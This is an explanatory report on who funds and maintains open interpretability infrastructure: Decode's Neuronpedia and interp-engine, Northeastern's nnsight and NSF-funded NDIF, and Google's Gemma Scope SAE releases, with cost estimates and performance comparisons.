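Ashgro, Decode's fiscal sponsor, administers the money but doesn't provide it. In Tallinn's recommended grant, for example, Ashgro is the receiving charity and Decode's work is the purpose. In the same round, Ashgro was also the receiving charity for Apart Research and Timaeus, two AI safety research groups. It also administered some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to other projects.

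This spares a team of two or three people the work of setting up and running a charity. It also lets the public donate through *Decode*, a fundraising page hosted at Ashgro for "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more". The page shows only one donor, Chanin, who thanks Lin's team for building the site.

The arrangement makes Decode's finances harder to trace. US charities have to publish annual tax returns, but a sponsor's return normally combines the figures for the projects it administers. Unless Decode or its donors publish separate figures, an outsider can't easily tell how much Decode received or spent.

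### What the team has to keep running

When Lin opened Neuronpedia's code and data in March 2025, the site covered 11 models and held more than 60 million features and similar items, over 50 million explanations and over three billion recorded activations. By October 2026 it listed 40 models. Gemma Scope 2 alone added more than 64 million features across ten models. In late January 2026 the team was still uploading dashboards and labels for weights that Google DeepMind had already finished.

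Besides storing all this, the team has to run models for live tests and steering. Steering takes more computing because the model also has to write a reply. For the Assistant Axis project, Neuronpedia shows a normal 70-billion-parameter Llama model beside a version in which the software limits certain activations, so that the model is less likely to drift out of its role as a helpful assistant.

New research methods also tend to need new interfaces. A page that shows one feature's top examples can't display a graph of the steps in a computation. Since June 2025 the team has added Circuit Tracer's graphs, a browser for over 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) and a display for natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. Lin recalled that the database design used to change significantly from week to week.

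Until 2025 the team usually built such additions with one researcher or group at a time. For example, to support AxBench, a Stanford benchmark that compares ways of steering a model, Neuronpedia had to let people search for "concepts" that did not come from an SAE. Everyone could then use the new search, but Lin's team had to write the code, discuss it with the researchers and check that it did what they intended. Lin thought this arrangement didn't scale, because each new collaboration added work for the same few engineers.

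Open-sourcing was supposed to let researchers, who understand their methods best, write the technical part, while Neuronpedia's engineers would handle the interface, make it work for many users, and merge the result into the public site. It would also let researchers run their own copies with private models or data, without waiting for Lin's team.

The team delayed most major changes for about two months while it cleaned up and documented the code. Lin expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term. He said the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented or organised for outsiders to use.

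Outsiders have contributed since then. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced contributions to natural language autoencoders in June 2026 and several community projects before that. It's hard to tell how much work this has saved, because Lin's team kept adding large new features. The public site's processors still cost money. But if Decode ran out of money, someone else could restart Neuronpedia from the published code and data, which would have been much harder before 2025.

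### Why Decode wrote its own engine

In January 2026 Neuronpedia ran several of its larger models on nnsight, the US-funded library, and Chanin and colleagues thanked nnsight's developers for their "tireless work". By August Decode had replaced nnsight for live use with interp-engine, which the team wrote from scratch with help from AI coding tools and released as open source.

The aim was to make experiments run nearly as fast as ordinary text generation. Services that offer language models to many users often run them with vLLM, a fast program. Lin (2026) explains in *Introducing* that vLLM normally gives researchers access only to the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads and adds to. Interp-engine builds on vLLM and lets researchers read or change activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names in every model.

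Lin reports that interp-engine processed over 40 times as much text per second as Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model. In a single demonstration with the same model, it finished about seven times faster and gave the same output. Decode ran these tests itself. Transformers is a general-purpose library that isn't built to serve many users at once, so a large gain over it is not surprising. The team also compared interp-engine's results for more than 50 models with those of other tools and found errors in some of those tools.

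A faster engine lets Neuronpedia serve more people with the same processors. Lin planned to use the gain for larger models, longer texts and higher usage limits, so Neuronpedia's computing bill may not fall. The team also has another piece of software to maintain. Lin promised to keep supporting new models because Neuronpedia relies on the engine. Decode therefore has a good reason to fix the engine, but only while it can afford to run the site.

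### Does Anthropic's support affect the site?

Neuronpedia hosts plenty of other people's work but gives Anthropic's much of its most prominent space. In October 2026, five of the nine featured releases on its homepage came from Anthropic or its Fellows, compared with five of all 35 releases, or six counting a related set of trained weights by Hanna and Piotrowski. Four of the six blog posts between January and August 2026 also led with Anthropic's methods.

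An innocent explanation is that Anthropic publishes a lot of interpretability research and Neuronpedia tries to host the newest methods. The timing can't show whether this explanation is right, because the collaborations and the support probably began within a few months of each other. The homepage gives no criteria for choosing what to feature.

Neuronpedia doesn't seem to hide inconvenient results. It hosts AxBench, whose full title includes the claim that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", the method behind SAELens and most of the site's dashboards. It also hosts releases from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, which all compete with Anthropic. When the Assistant Axis demonstration opened, Chanin and colleagues invited visitors to try to break it and warned that it was "not unbreakable".

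An effect on priorities is more plausible. Decode has few engineers, and a company with a finished paper, working code and staff to answer questions is easier to work with than a student who has none of these. Anthropic would have this advantage even if it gave Decode no money. Anthropic also gets a public demonstration of each method on a site that many researchers already use.

Google DeepMind is in a similar position, although it isn't on the list of supporters. The homepage also features the two Gemma Scope releases from its team led by Nanda. Nanda suggested the appeal for Gemma Scope dashboards and wrote on Manifund that he expected to fund at least part of it. If he did, he directed charitable money towards displaying his own team's work. Outside researchers benefited too, but he was not a neutral judge of how useful the dashboards would be.

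None of the 40 models on Neuronpedia is a version of Claude, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Visitors can use the site to test whether Anthropic's methods work on models from Google, Meta and others, but not to check what Anthropic reports about Claude.

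## Who pays for nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric?

The US government pays for most of nnsight and NDIF. In May 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, announced a $9 million award to Northeastern University to build them. NSF also helps pay for the computers in Illinois that NDIF runs on, through separate awards. Open Philanthropy had been supporting David Bau, the professor who leads the project, for about two years when the $9 million award was announced. Its grants were for research, and their published descriptions don't mention either tool.

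### How an experiment runs on a distant computer

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate nnsight with activation patching, a standard test that copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Their prompts are "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". At layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, they replace the activation for "Louvre" with the one for the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris", which suggests that the copied activation carried the information about the building.

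To run this remotely, nnsight first downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no parameters. A laptop can hold this outline even for a very large model. When the researcher writes a line that reads the output of layer 5, no output exists yet, so nnsight gives her a placeholder and records the operation. It also records anything she does to the placeholder. By the end of her code block, nnsight has the complete intervention graph.

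The paper describes the model as a graph of values V and operations A, and the experiment as a second, much smaller graph of values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of links join them:

G ⊆ V × A′

S ⊆ V′ × A

The links in G, called getters, carry values from the model into the experiment. The links in S, called setters, carry edited values back. In the Louvre example, a getter passes the output of layer 5 to the copying operation, and a setter puts the result where the next layer will read it. The combined graph can't contain a loop. For instance, the researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because the layer 20 value would depend on the change.

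The library then sends the graph to NDIF as text. NDIF splits a very large model across many processors, each holding a slice of the parameters, and gives every processor a copy of the graph. When the experiment needs a whole activation, NDIF gathers its pieces from the processors, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result again. It clears from memory any values she hasn't marked for saving.

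Anthropic's Garcon runs any code its users write, so two people can't safely share one copy of a model. An nnsight request is safer because it contains only a graph of recorded operations, and its edits don't permanently alter the model.

Researchers could also pool computers through Petals, a service in which volunteers' machines each run some of a model's layers. But Petals has to send activations back to the researcher's computer for editing. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, Petals and NDIF took about the same time to process ordinary text. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it makes the edits on the server.

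### Is NDIF faster?

The developers timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, both on processors reserved for one researcher and through NDIF. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, own processors | One run, own processors | Set-up, NDIF | One run, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
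| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, but only if you count loading time. The run itself took longer on NDIF for every model they list, partly because the request and results travel over a network.

How much this matters depends on how many runs the researcher needs. With Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saved her about 43 seconds at the start but added about 0.38 seconds to each run. After about 114 runs in one session, she would have finished sooner on her own processors. NDIF's main advantage is that she doesn't need to own any.

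The choice of library also makes little difference to patching time. On the same reserved processors, nnsight, TransformerLens and two similar libraries each took about a third of a second to patch Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 5 or 6 for the others, probably because the version tested converted the weights into its own format.

### One copy or five

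Each loaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB of memory, so five university groups with their own copies would need 4,050 GB, while a single 810 GB copy could serve them all. With 80 GB processors, the groups would need 55 for separate copies or 11 for a shared one. The actual numbers would be higher because activations also need memory. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* makes the same argument, calling a separate copy for every scientist "prohibitively expensive".

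This comparison favors NDIF, because few groups would keep such a model loaded all year rather than rent processors when they needed them. If five groups each needed the model for 5% of the year, together they would pay for a quarter of a year, which is less than the cost of one shared copy that is always on.

But much of that rented time would be wasted. A researcher who runs a five-second experiment every five minutes for four hours, and reads the results in between, would use four minutes of computing but have to reserve 11 processors the whole time. She could release them between runs, but reloading the model each time would take roughly four minutes if loading time grows with model size as it did in the tests. On a shared copy, other people's experiments can run between hers. In principle, 60 such researchers could share one copy, though they would face long waits near that limit.

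Sharing therefore saves the most when people run short experiments with pauses in between, and little when a long job keeps the processors busy throughout.

NDIF also saves engineering work. A group with enough processors for the 405B model still has to split it across several machines and adapt its experiment to run on the split model. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, estimated that the hardware and engineering required put models above about 100 billion parameters out of reach for most academics in practice.

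### How well does the sharing work?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested a version of NDIF in which users took turns using a shared model. The developers simulated between 1 and 100 users sending short requests to Llama 3.1 8B on a single processor. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The team planned to let NDIF combine several users' requests in one run of the model. NDIF's website now describes users as "sharing preloaded models simultaneously", which could mean that it now combines requests or just that users take turns with the same model.

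The largest models may not always be loaded. An unofficial mirror of NDIF's home page marks the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". The page doesn't define these terms, but presumably a hot model is ready to use and a warm one needs time to load.

The hardware listed on the mirror fits this reading. It includes one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six servers with four A40s each. The official site names the same two types but gives no numbers. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the H200 server has 1,128 GB. Loading Llama 3.1 405B would leave 318 GB free, which is too little for DeepSeek R1 even at one byte per parameter. If NDIF swaps these models in and out, some users of its largest models have to wait for them to load, which is the delay that sharing was supposed to remove.

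There is less evidence on reliability. The load test used a small model for 30 seconds at a time, so it can't show how often the service is down or how long people wait for the 405B model in a busy week.

### Who can use it, and for which models?

NDIF is free to use, and people sign in through CILogin, a service that checks university accounts. NDIF's website is inconsistent about whether users also need a US affiliation or collaborator, but they probably do. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for an independent tool that can send experiments to NDIF, warns that access is for "US-based users" only. NDIF's own rule is slightly broader, since a researcher in London could qualify through a collaborator in Boston. Researchers abroad without a US collaborator can still use nnsight and run NDIF's server software, but they have to find their own processors.

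Users also need permission from the model's owner. To send a request, nnsight has to fetch the model's outline from Hugging Face, where companies such as Meta decide who can access their models. Someone whom Meta has refused access to a model therefore can't use it through NDIF either.

In April 2026 NDIF's home page listed Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offered to load other models on request, including checkpoints, the copies that developers save at different stages of training. Researchers can use these to study how a model acquires an ability. People who don't write code can run some experiments in Workbench, a web application.

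The service offers no closed models such as Claude, because public funding for processors doesn't give researchers access to weights that a company keeps secret. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) made this limit clear at the start, naming Meta and Mistral AI as examples of companies whose models researchers would study.

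### What the $9 million covers

NSF announced the award as $9 million but is committing the money in stages. It obligated $1,609,400 at the start (obligated money is legally committed, whether or not the university has spent it). HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a page on a government spending tracker, showed a total of $6,191,643 obligated when it was last modified on 12 August 2025.

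The agreement runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, so the full $9 million would come to $2.25 million a year. At that rate, the $6.19 million NSF had committed by August 2025 would last until about the end of January 2027. NSF would need to commit another $2.81 million to reach the announced total, and it may have added some of that since then.

Besides NDIF and nnsight, the award pays for a national training programme with online courses and workshops, which Northeastern runs with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The published descriptions don't divide the money between these parts, so outsiders can't tell how much nnsight alone has cost.

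NDIF lists five professors as investigators, three software engineers and a manager for technical outreach. An outside board of 11 people advises the project on its direction and on what researchers need. TransformerLens has one primary maintainer, whose pay, if any, is not public. If a member of NDIF's staff leaves, their institution can advertise the vacancy and the award can pay a successor, so a single departure is much less likely to stall NDIF than TransformerLens.

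The $9 million doesn't include the processors, which the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides. According to HigherGov's record, no subawards are planned, so Illinois apparently doesn't receive any of Northeastern's money. NSF funds the Illinois machines directly. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reports one such award, for two systems that also serve many other projects.

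The value of NDIF's share is not public. If the mirror's hardware information is correct, NDIF has 32 processors. At an assumed average price of $2 per processor-hour, renting them would cost about $560,000 a year, or a quarter of the award's yearly average. This estimate is rough because an H200 costs far more to rent than an A40 and the supercomputing centre doesn't pay retail prices.

It is also somewhat unclear which of the two systems provides NDIF's computing. In 2024 NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* presented DeltaAI, then about to launch, as the future host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also called DeltaAI their primary computing infrastructure. NDIF's website now names Delta instead. The website is probably right, since the people who run the service maintain it, and the project may have moved from DeltaAI to Delta.

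### The grants that came first

Open Philanthropy began supporting Bau's research in April 2022 with a grant whose amount doesn't appear in its later announcements. It then granted $562,128 over two years, apparently in the award it elsewhere dates to November 2022. The stated purpose was research on interpreting large language models.

Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a further $116,072 for Sam Marks to work as a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records the largest grant, $1,095,017 over two years, again for Bau's research on language models. The three known amounts total $1,773,217.

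| When | Payer | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Not known | Bau's research |
| Probably November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | Marks's postdoctoral position |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
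| May 2024 to April 2028 | NSF | $9 million announced; $6,191,643 obligated by August 2025 | NDIF, nnsight and training |
| Separately | NSF | NDIF's share not public | Computing on Delta and DeltaAI |

The closest documented link between these grants and the tools is in the nnsight paper's acknowledgements. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit the NSF award with supporting NDIF and nnsight, and thank Open Philanthropy for supporting six of the paper's 20 authors, including Bau and Marks. The joint first authors, Fiotto-Kaufman and Alexander Loftus, are not among the six. One other author received money from Manifund's regrantors, and another had a postdoctoral fellowship.

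Philanthropic funders paid some of the people who worked on the paper, but the acknowledgements don't show how much of their time went into the code. Marks, for example, could have used nnsight for his own research and advised on its design without writing much of the code.

The dates suggest that nnsight existed before NSF's money could have paid for much of it. The award's description refers to the library as "to be created", but Bau's memo linked to technical documentation for nnsight on 4 July 2024, nine weeks after the award began. The work probably started before the award, though a small team could have written a first version in nine weeks. Open Philanthropy was one of the laboratory's funders at that time, so it may have paid for part of the work indirectly. Northeastern's own funds or other grants could also have paid for some of it.

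By 2022 Bau had written an earlier library, baukit, which helps researchers read and edit activations on their own machines but can't send experiments to a remote server. So his laboratory was already making such tools for its own work, much as Nanda was when he wrote TransformerLens.

The research itself may have helped win the award. Northeastern's project page lists six of the laboratory's earlier papers as related publications. Eric Todd, Nikhil Prakash and Koyena Pal, who were each first author on one of those papers, were among the people Open Philanthropy supported at the time of the nnsight paper. But NSF has not published its reviewers' reasons, so any claim that the grants made the award possible is a guess.

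### Did the cuts at NSF affect the project?

NSF cancelled many grants and lost staff in 2025, but NDIF's award survived the first wave of cuts. In August 2025, HigherGov still listed the project as ongoing, with the same end date of April 2028 and nearly four times as much money obligated as originally.

NDIF also had NSF's public support in 2026. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, which appeared after a meeting in March 2026, features NDIF among the projects of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers computing, data and software. The entry is weak evidence about the project's finances because it doesn't mention the budget and still describes what NDIF "will provide", although the service was already running. It would not show a late instalment or a shortage of programme staff.

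The political case for the project has changed since 2024. When NSF announced the award, its programme director for NDIF linked the project to President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. NSF now presents NAIRR as part of the effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NDIF fits both aims, which may have protected it. But it relies on NSF for both its staff and its computers, so it is vulnerable if the agency's priorities change again.

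### What follows the award?

No successor to the award has been announced. Bau's 2024 memo describes the NSF service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions. He imagines several providers offering the same interface. Some would host closed models for the companies that own them, so outside scientists and auditors could examine the models without receiving their weights.

Companies would need to trust that nobody could steal those weights through the service. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service. Most experiments return only a few numbers, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter. With a tight enough limit, copying the model out would take months or years, even for all the users together, and the provider would have time to notice.

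That plan would bring in new funders, because a company or regulator that wanted a model examined would have a reason to pay. So far, NDIF's website lists only open-weight models. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues invited commercial providers to adopt the system, but a company that accepts also lets outsiders find and publish its model's faults.

NAIRR is another possible source of support. NSF wants to turn it from a pilot into a lasting national resource, which could keep processors available to NDIF after April 2028. But someone would still have to pay the engineers who add new models, repair the service and answer users' questions. If NSF stopped paying, researchers would keep nnsight and the published server code, but those who don't have large machines would lose access to the biggest models until another host took over.

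## What do companies release, and who looks after it afterwards?

Google appears to have paid for Gemma Scope by itself. Google DeepMind trained the first set of Gemma Scope weights, for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set for Gemma 3, which Google believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and the start-up Goodfire have also released tools or weights.

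After a release, somebody has to write code that loads the weights, build pages that show what is in them, and help people who get stuck. Decode Research, which depends mainly on donations, does much of this work for Gemma Scope.

### What Google trained

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the residual stream after both have added to it. The two models have 68 layers in total, so training SAEs of two sizes at each place produced 408 SAEs. The team also trained a few with about a million features each.

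Coverage of other models was thin. Gemma 2 27B and Google's chat-tuned version of the 9B model each had SAEs at only three layers. The other SAEs were for base models, which only continue a text, so researchers had few SAEs for studying why a chatbot refuses a request.

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, in both base and chat versions. For the chat versions, Google's team took the SAEs it had trained on the base models and trained them a little further on the chat models' replies, which was faster than training new ones.

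The new release also has transcoders on every layer. An SAE describes the state of a model at one point, but not how the model got there. A transcoder takes the numbers that enter an MLP and learns to predict the numbers that come out, again using only a few active features:

f = σ(Ex + a)

y′ = Df + b + Wx

Here x is the MLP's input and y′ approximates its output. The last term, which Google included in some versions, handles any part of the MLP's computation that amounts to multiplying x by a fixed matrix, so the features only have to capture the rest.

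In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A model with L layers therefore has L(L + 1)/2 such connections, which is 351 for the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B and 1,953 for the 62-layer 27B model. Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, probably because the number of connections grows so quickly. The team reduced the computation by writing code that skips inactive features and by building each cross-layer transcoder from single-layer ones it had already trained.

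| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B in full, 27B at three layers | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B in full |
| Chat models | 9B at three layers | All five sizes |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model |
| Cross-layer transcoders | None | 270M and 1B |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
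| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Computing | Over 20% of GPT-3's training | No total given |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

### What would Gemma Scope have cost?

Google has not published how much it spent, but the first release includes enough detail for a rough estimate. All dollar figures in this part are calculated from assumed prices, so they show what an outsider might have paid rather than what Google spent.

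GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Google's other comparison, 15% of the computing for Gemma 2 9B, gives nearly the same answer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, and Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens:

0.15 × 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²²

The team trained most of the SAEs on TPUv3 chips, an older type of Google processor. Lieberum and colleagues report that, for one common size of SAE, each chip ran at about 62 trillion operations per second, or about 51% of its top speed. At that rate, the whole job would take about 280,000 chip-hours and cost about $560,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia's newer H100 processors, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 44,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $90,000 at the same hourly price.

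The cost of storage is harder to estimate. Keeping 22.5 petabytes at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $450,000 a month, but Google probably paid far less. At these prices, storing the activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B for 100 days would cost about $7,300, while regenerating them by running the model again would cost about $1,300. But Lieberum and colleagues found that on Google's systems, storing activations was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them.

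An outside group could avoid most of the storage by training on activations as the model produces them. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this for teams that are short of disk space or already know which settings they want.

A reasonable range is therefore about $100,000 to $1 million. The low end is based on newer processors and almost no storage, and the high end on TPUv3 chips and one month of storage at the full assumed price.

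Neither end of the range includes salaries, which could easily cost as much as the computing. The paper has ten authors, and three months' work from each at $300,000 a year would add $750,000. Google's figure is "over 20%", so the true total is somewhat higher, and it's unclear whether that figure includes failed runs and experiments with settings.

The same calculation isn't possible for Gemma Scope 2 without a figure for the computing it used. It probably cost several times as much, though, because the stored data grew about fivefold and the release includes more expensive kinds of network.

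### Why so few outsiders could do it

A single SAE is cheap to train. Google needed 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, or 195 chip-hours, and costs about $390 at the price above.

The full set is expensive because it covers so many parts of the model. Gemma 2 9B has 126 places for an SAE, and Google released about five versions for each, some using more features at a time than others. For this model alone, the SAEs of this one size cost about $250,000.

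Researchers need that coverage for some questions. With an SAE at a single layer, they can see that a feature is active but can't follow how earlier layers produced it or how later ones use it. Before Gemma Scope, researchers studying larger models had mostly looked at one layer.

Donors paid for some SAE training outside the companies, but on a much smaller scale. According to Manifund, Neel Nanda gave $4,000 to a project called "Train great open-source sparse autoencoders" more than two years ago. That would pay for about ten SAEs of the size above, with nothing left for storage or anyone's time. He gave $55,000 to another project for four to six months of research on improving SAEs.

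Besides money, training SAEs takes fast disks, because these small networks get through data very quickly. Training just one on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second. Google's engineers built servers that read each piece of data once and passed it to several training jobs, and they had to handle jobs that crashed or fell behind.

A university group with good engineers and access to a large cluster could still train SAEs for every layer of a model. A Fudan University team did this for Llama 3.1 8B in the same year, in Llama Scope.

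### Who paid for the dashboards?

Google released the first Gemma Scope with evaluation results, a tutorial and Mishax, a tool its researchers had used for much of the work. It didn't release the stored activations, which few people could have used anyway. They took up 20 pebibytes, which would take about eight months to download at one gibibyte per second.

Neuronpedia offered an interactive demo from the start, but most of the more than 30 million features did not yet have dashboards. Decode took on making them. When it applied for funding on Manifund, it planned to make 40 million dashboards and have a language model label every feature, and it had finished about 20%.

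The applicants wrote that they had already agreed on an amount and would spend all of it on computing, but didn't publish the figure. At one cent per dashboard, the job would have cost $400,000, three times the largest grant Decode is known to have received. The real cost was probably well under a cent per dashboard.

It is also unclear who paid. Nanda suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of the project, but Manifund's record of his donations shows no payment to it. Another donor may have covered the whole sum, or Nanda may have arranged funding outside Manifund. Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features and similar items by March 2025, so Decode had probably made most of the dashboards by then.

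There is no public sign that Google contributed. The applicants wrote that Decode had other funding but none for this task. If so, Google had not paid for the dashboards by the time of the appeal.

Another comment shows that Decode and Google worked closely together. When Austin Chen remarked that the application was rather sparse, Johnny Lin replied on Manifund that he had worried about revealing details Google DeepMind might want to keep private. He then added more information, since Gemma Scope was already public. Google may well have given Decode early access, advice or staff time, but Lin's comment isn't evidence that Google paid Decode.

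A smaller grant may have helped too. According to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, which argues for letting individuals distribute charitable money, Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 in July 2023, which he used to release SAELens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. The connection to Gemma Scope is a bit doubtful, because the grant paid for six months of research and Google released the weights a year after Bloom received the money.

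### What happens to the weights after release

Google still offers the weights from Lieberum and colleagues to people who study Gemma 2. Published weights don't stop working by themselves, so keeping them available costs very little.

However, researchers found flaws in the Gemma 2 SAEs. Google says the Matryoshka method, in which smaller SAEs sit inside a larger one, fixes some of these flaws. It used this method for Gemma 3 but did not update the Gemma 2 SAEs. A researcher in the middle of a Gemma 2 project therefore has to accept the flaws, train new SAEs, or switch models and repeat earlier experiments.

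The Hugging Face page for Google's Gemma Scope 2 weights for the 4B chat model gives instructions for loading them with SAELens, a library that Google doesn't run. The instructions look like a general template, with blanks for the release and SAE names and an example from GPT-2. The list of possible names is at an address under Bloom's account, although David Chanin now maintains the library. If SAELens stopped working with new versions of other software, Google's weights would become much harder to use.

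Dashboards also take more computing than they used to. For one feature of Gemma 3 12B, Neuronpedia searched 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens. The Gemma 2 2B dashboard described earlier used about 2 million tokens. The larger search gives better evidence about features that are rarely active, but Decode has to run the model on almost 50 times as much text.

(The Gemma 3 feature happens to respond to "mentions of grants or sponsored funding support", according to OpenAI's o4-mini. A visitor to the site requested that label, so users do a little of the work as well.)

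Google's team thanks Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges for the dashboards, teaching materials and displays of its transcoders. In practice, Google pays for the large training run and Decode finds the money for much of the work that follows. This division makes some sense because donors would struggle to pay for the training and Decode is good at building websites. But Google's most visible interpretability release now depends on a team of two or three people whose funding is uncertain.

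### What other companies have released

Companies were releasing interpretability tools long before SAEs became popular. In 2019, Facebook released Captum, a free library that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Google followed in 2020 with the Language Interpretability Tool, later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool, which lets people edit an example in a web browser and compare the model's predictions before and after. OpenAI launched Microscope the same year, a website with images of what individual neurons in vision models respond to.

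These tools need different amounts of upkeep. Microscope showed finished images for a fixed set of models, so OpenAI could leave it unchanged, although it would seem more dated every year. Captum's maintainers have to update it as PyTorch changes. That work is probably easier for a company to justify because Captum's users include engineers who want to explain ordinary machine-learning models used in business, a much larger group than the researchers who use TransformerLens.

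OpenAI's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger in March 2024. Researchers could use it to investigate why GPT-2 Small chose one next word over another, tracing the choice back through neurons and attention heads. OpenAI dissolved the team two months later. Anyone could still copy the code, but the people who knew it best were no longer responsible for maintaining it.

That June, OpenAI published research on a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. It released SAEs for GPT-2 Small but not the one for GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues point out that other researchers find it hard to build on SAEs for proprietary models. Even with the SAE's weights, they would not have the model's activations to put into it.

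Anthropic's circuit-tracer has a better record of upkeep, partly because people outside the company help. It takes a model that already has transcoders and works out how the features influenced one another on a single prompt. The steps are roughly these:

1. The program runs the prompt and uses the transcoders to replace each MLP's output with a sum of active features, plus whatever the transcoders missed.
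2. It freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from that run.
3. It calculates how much each feature contributed directly to each later feature and to the next word.
4. It removes the weak contributions and draws the rest as a graph.

Freezing the attention patterns makes the third step simple. Suppose feature s is active with strength f and adds f times the direction d to the residual stream, while feature t reads the stream along the direction e. Leaving aside rescaling and the paths through attention, s contributes f(e · d) to the input of t. If f is 4 and e · d is 0.5, the contribution is 2. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the attention heads attended where they did, which may be the interesting part of some prompts.

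Google's team used this method to test its own transcoders. It gave Gemma 3 1B an abbreviation to complete, "The National Data Authority (N", and counted how many features it took to account for a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones, so their graphs were easier to read. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding, although Google's published graph covers a single prompt.

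One company's release made another's more useful. Anthropic supplies a method but not Claude's weights, and Google supplies an open-weight model with the transcoders the method needs. Upkeep is also shared, since Chanin of Decode and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF helped write the January 2026 version of circuit-tracer. Anthropic also relies on Neuronpedia to display its 2026 releases, such as natural language autoencoders.

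Alibaba's approach is closer to Google's. With Qwen Scope, it released SAEs for its own open-weight Qwen models. Goodfire, which has no large language model of its own to promote, trained and released SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

### Why give it away?

When Lieberum and colleagues at Google announced the first release, they said they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". If researchers choose Gemma, Google gets free studies of its own models, and some of the findings probably apply to Gemini, the commercial models whose weights it keeps private.

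Google's team also published a list of questions it wanted others to answer, including whether SAEs can detect the traces that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) leaves inside a model. Five months after the release, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studied fine-tuning and introduced Gemma Scope 2 in its background material. The authors may have chosen the topic without seeing Google's list, but this is the kind of research Google hoped to encourage.

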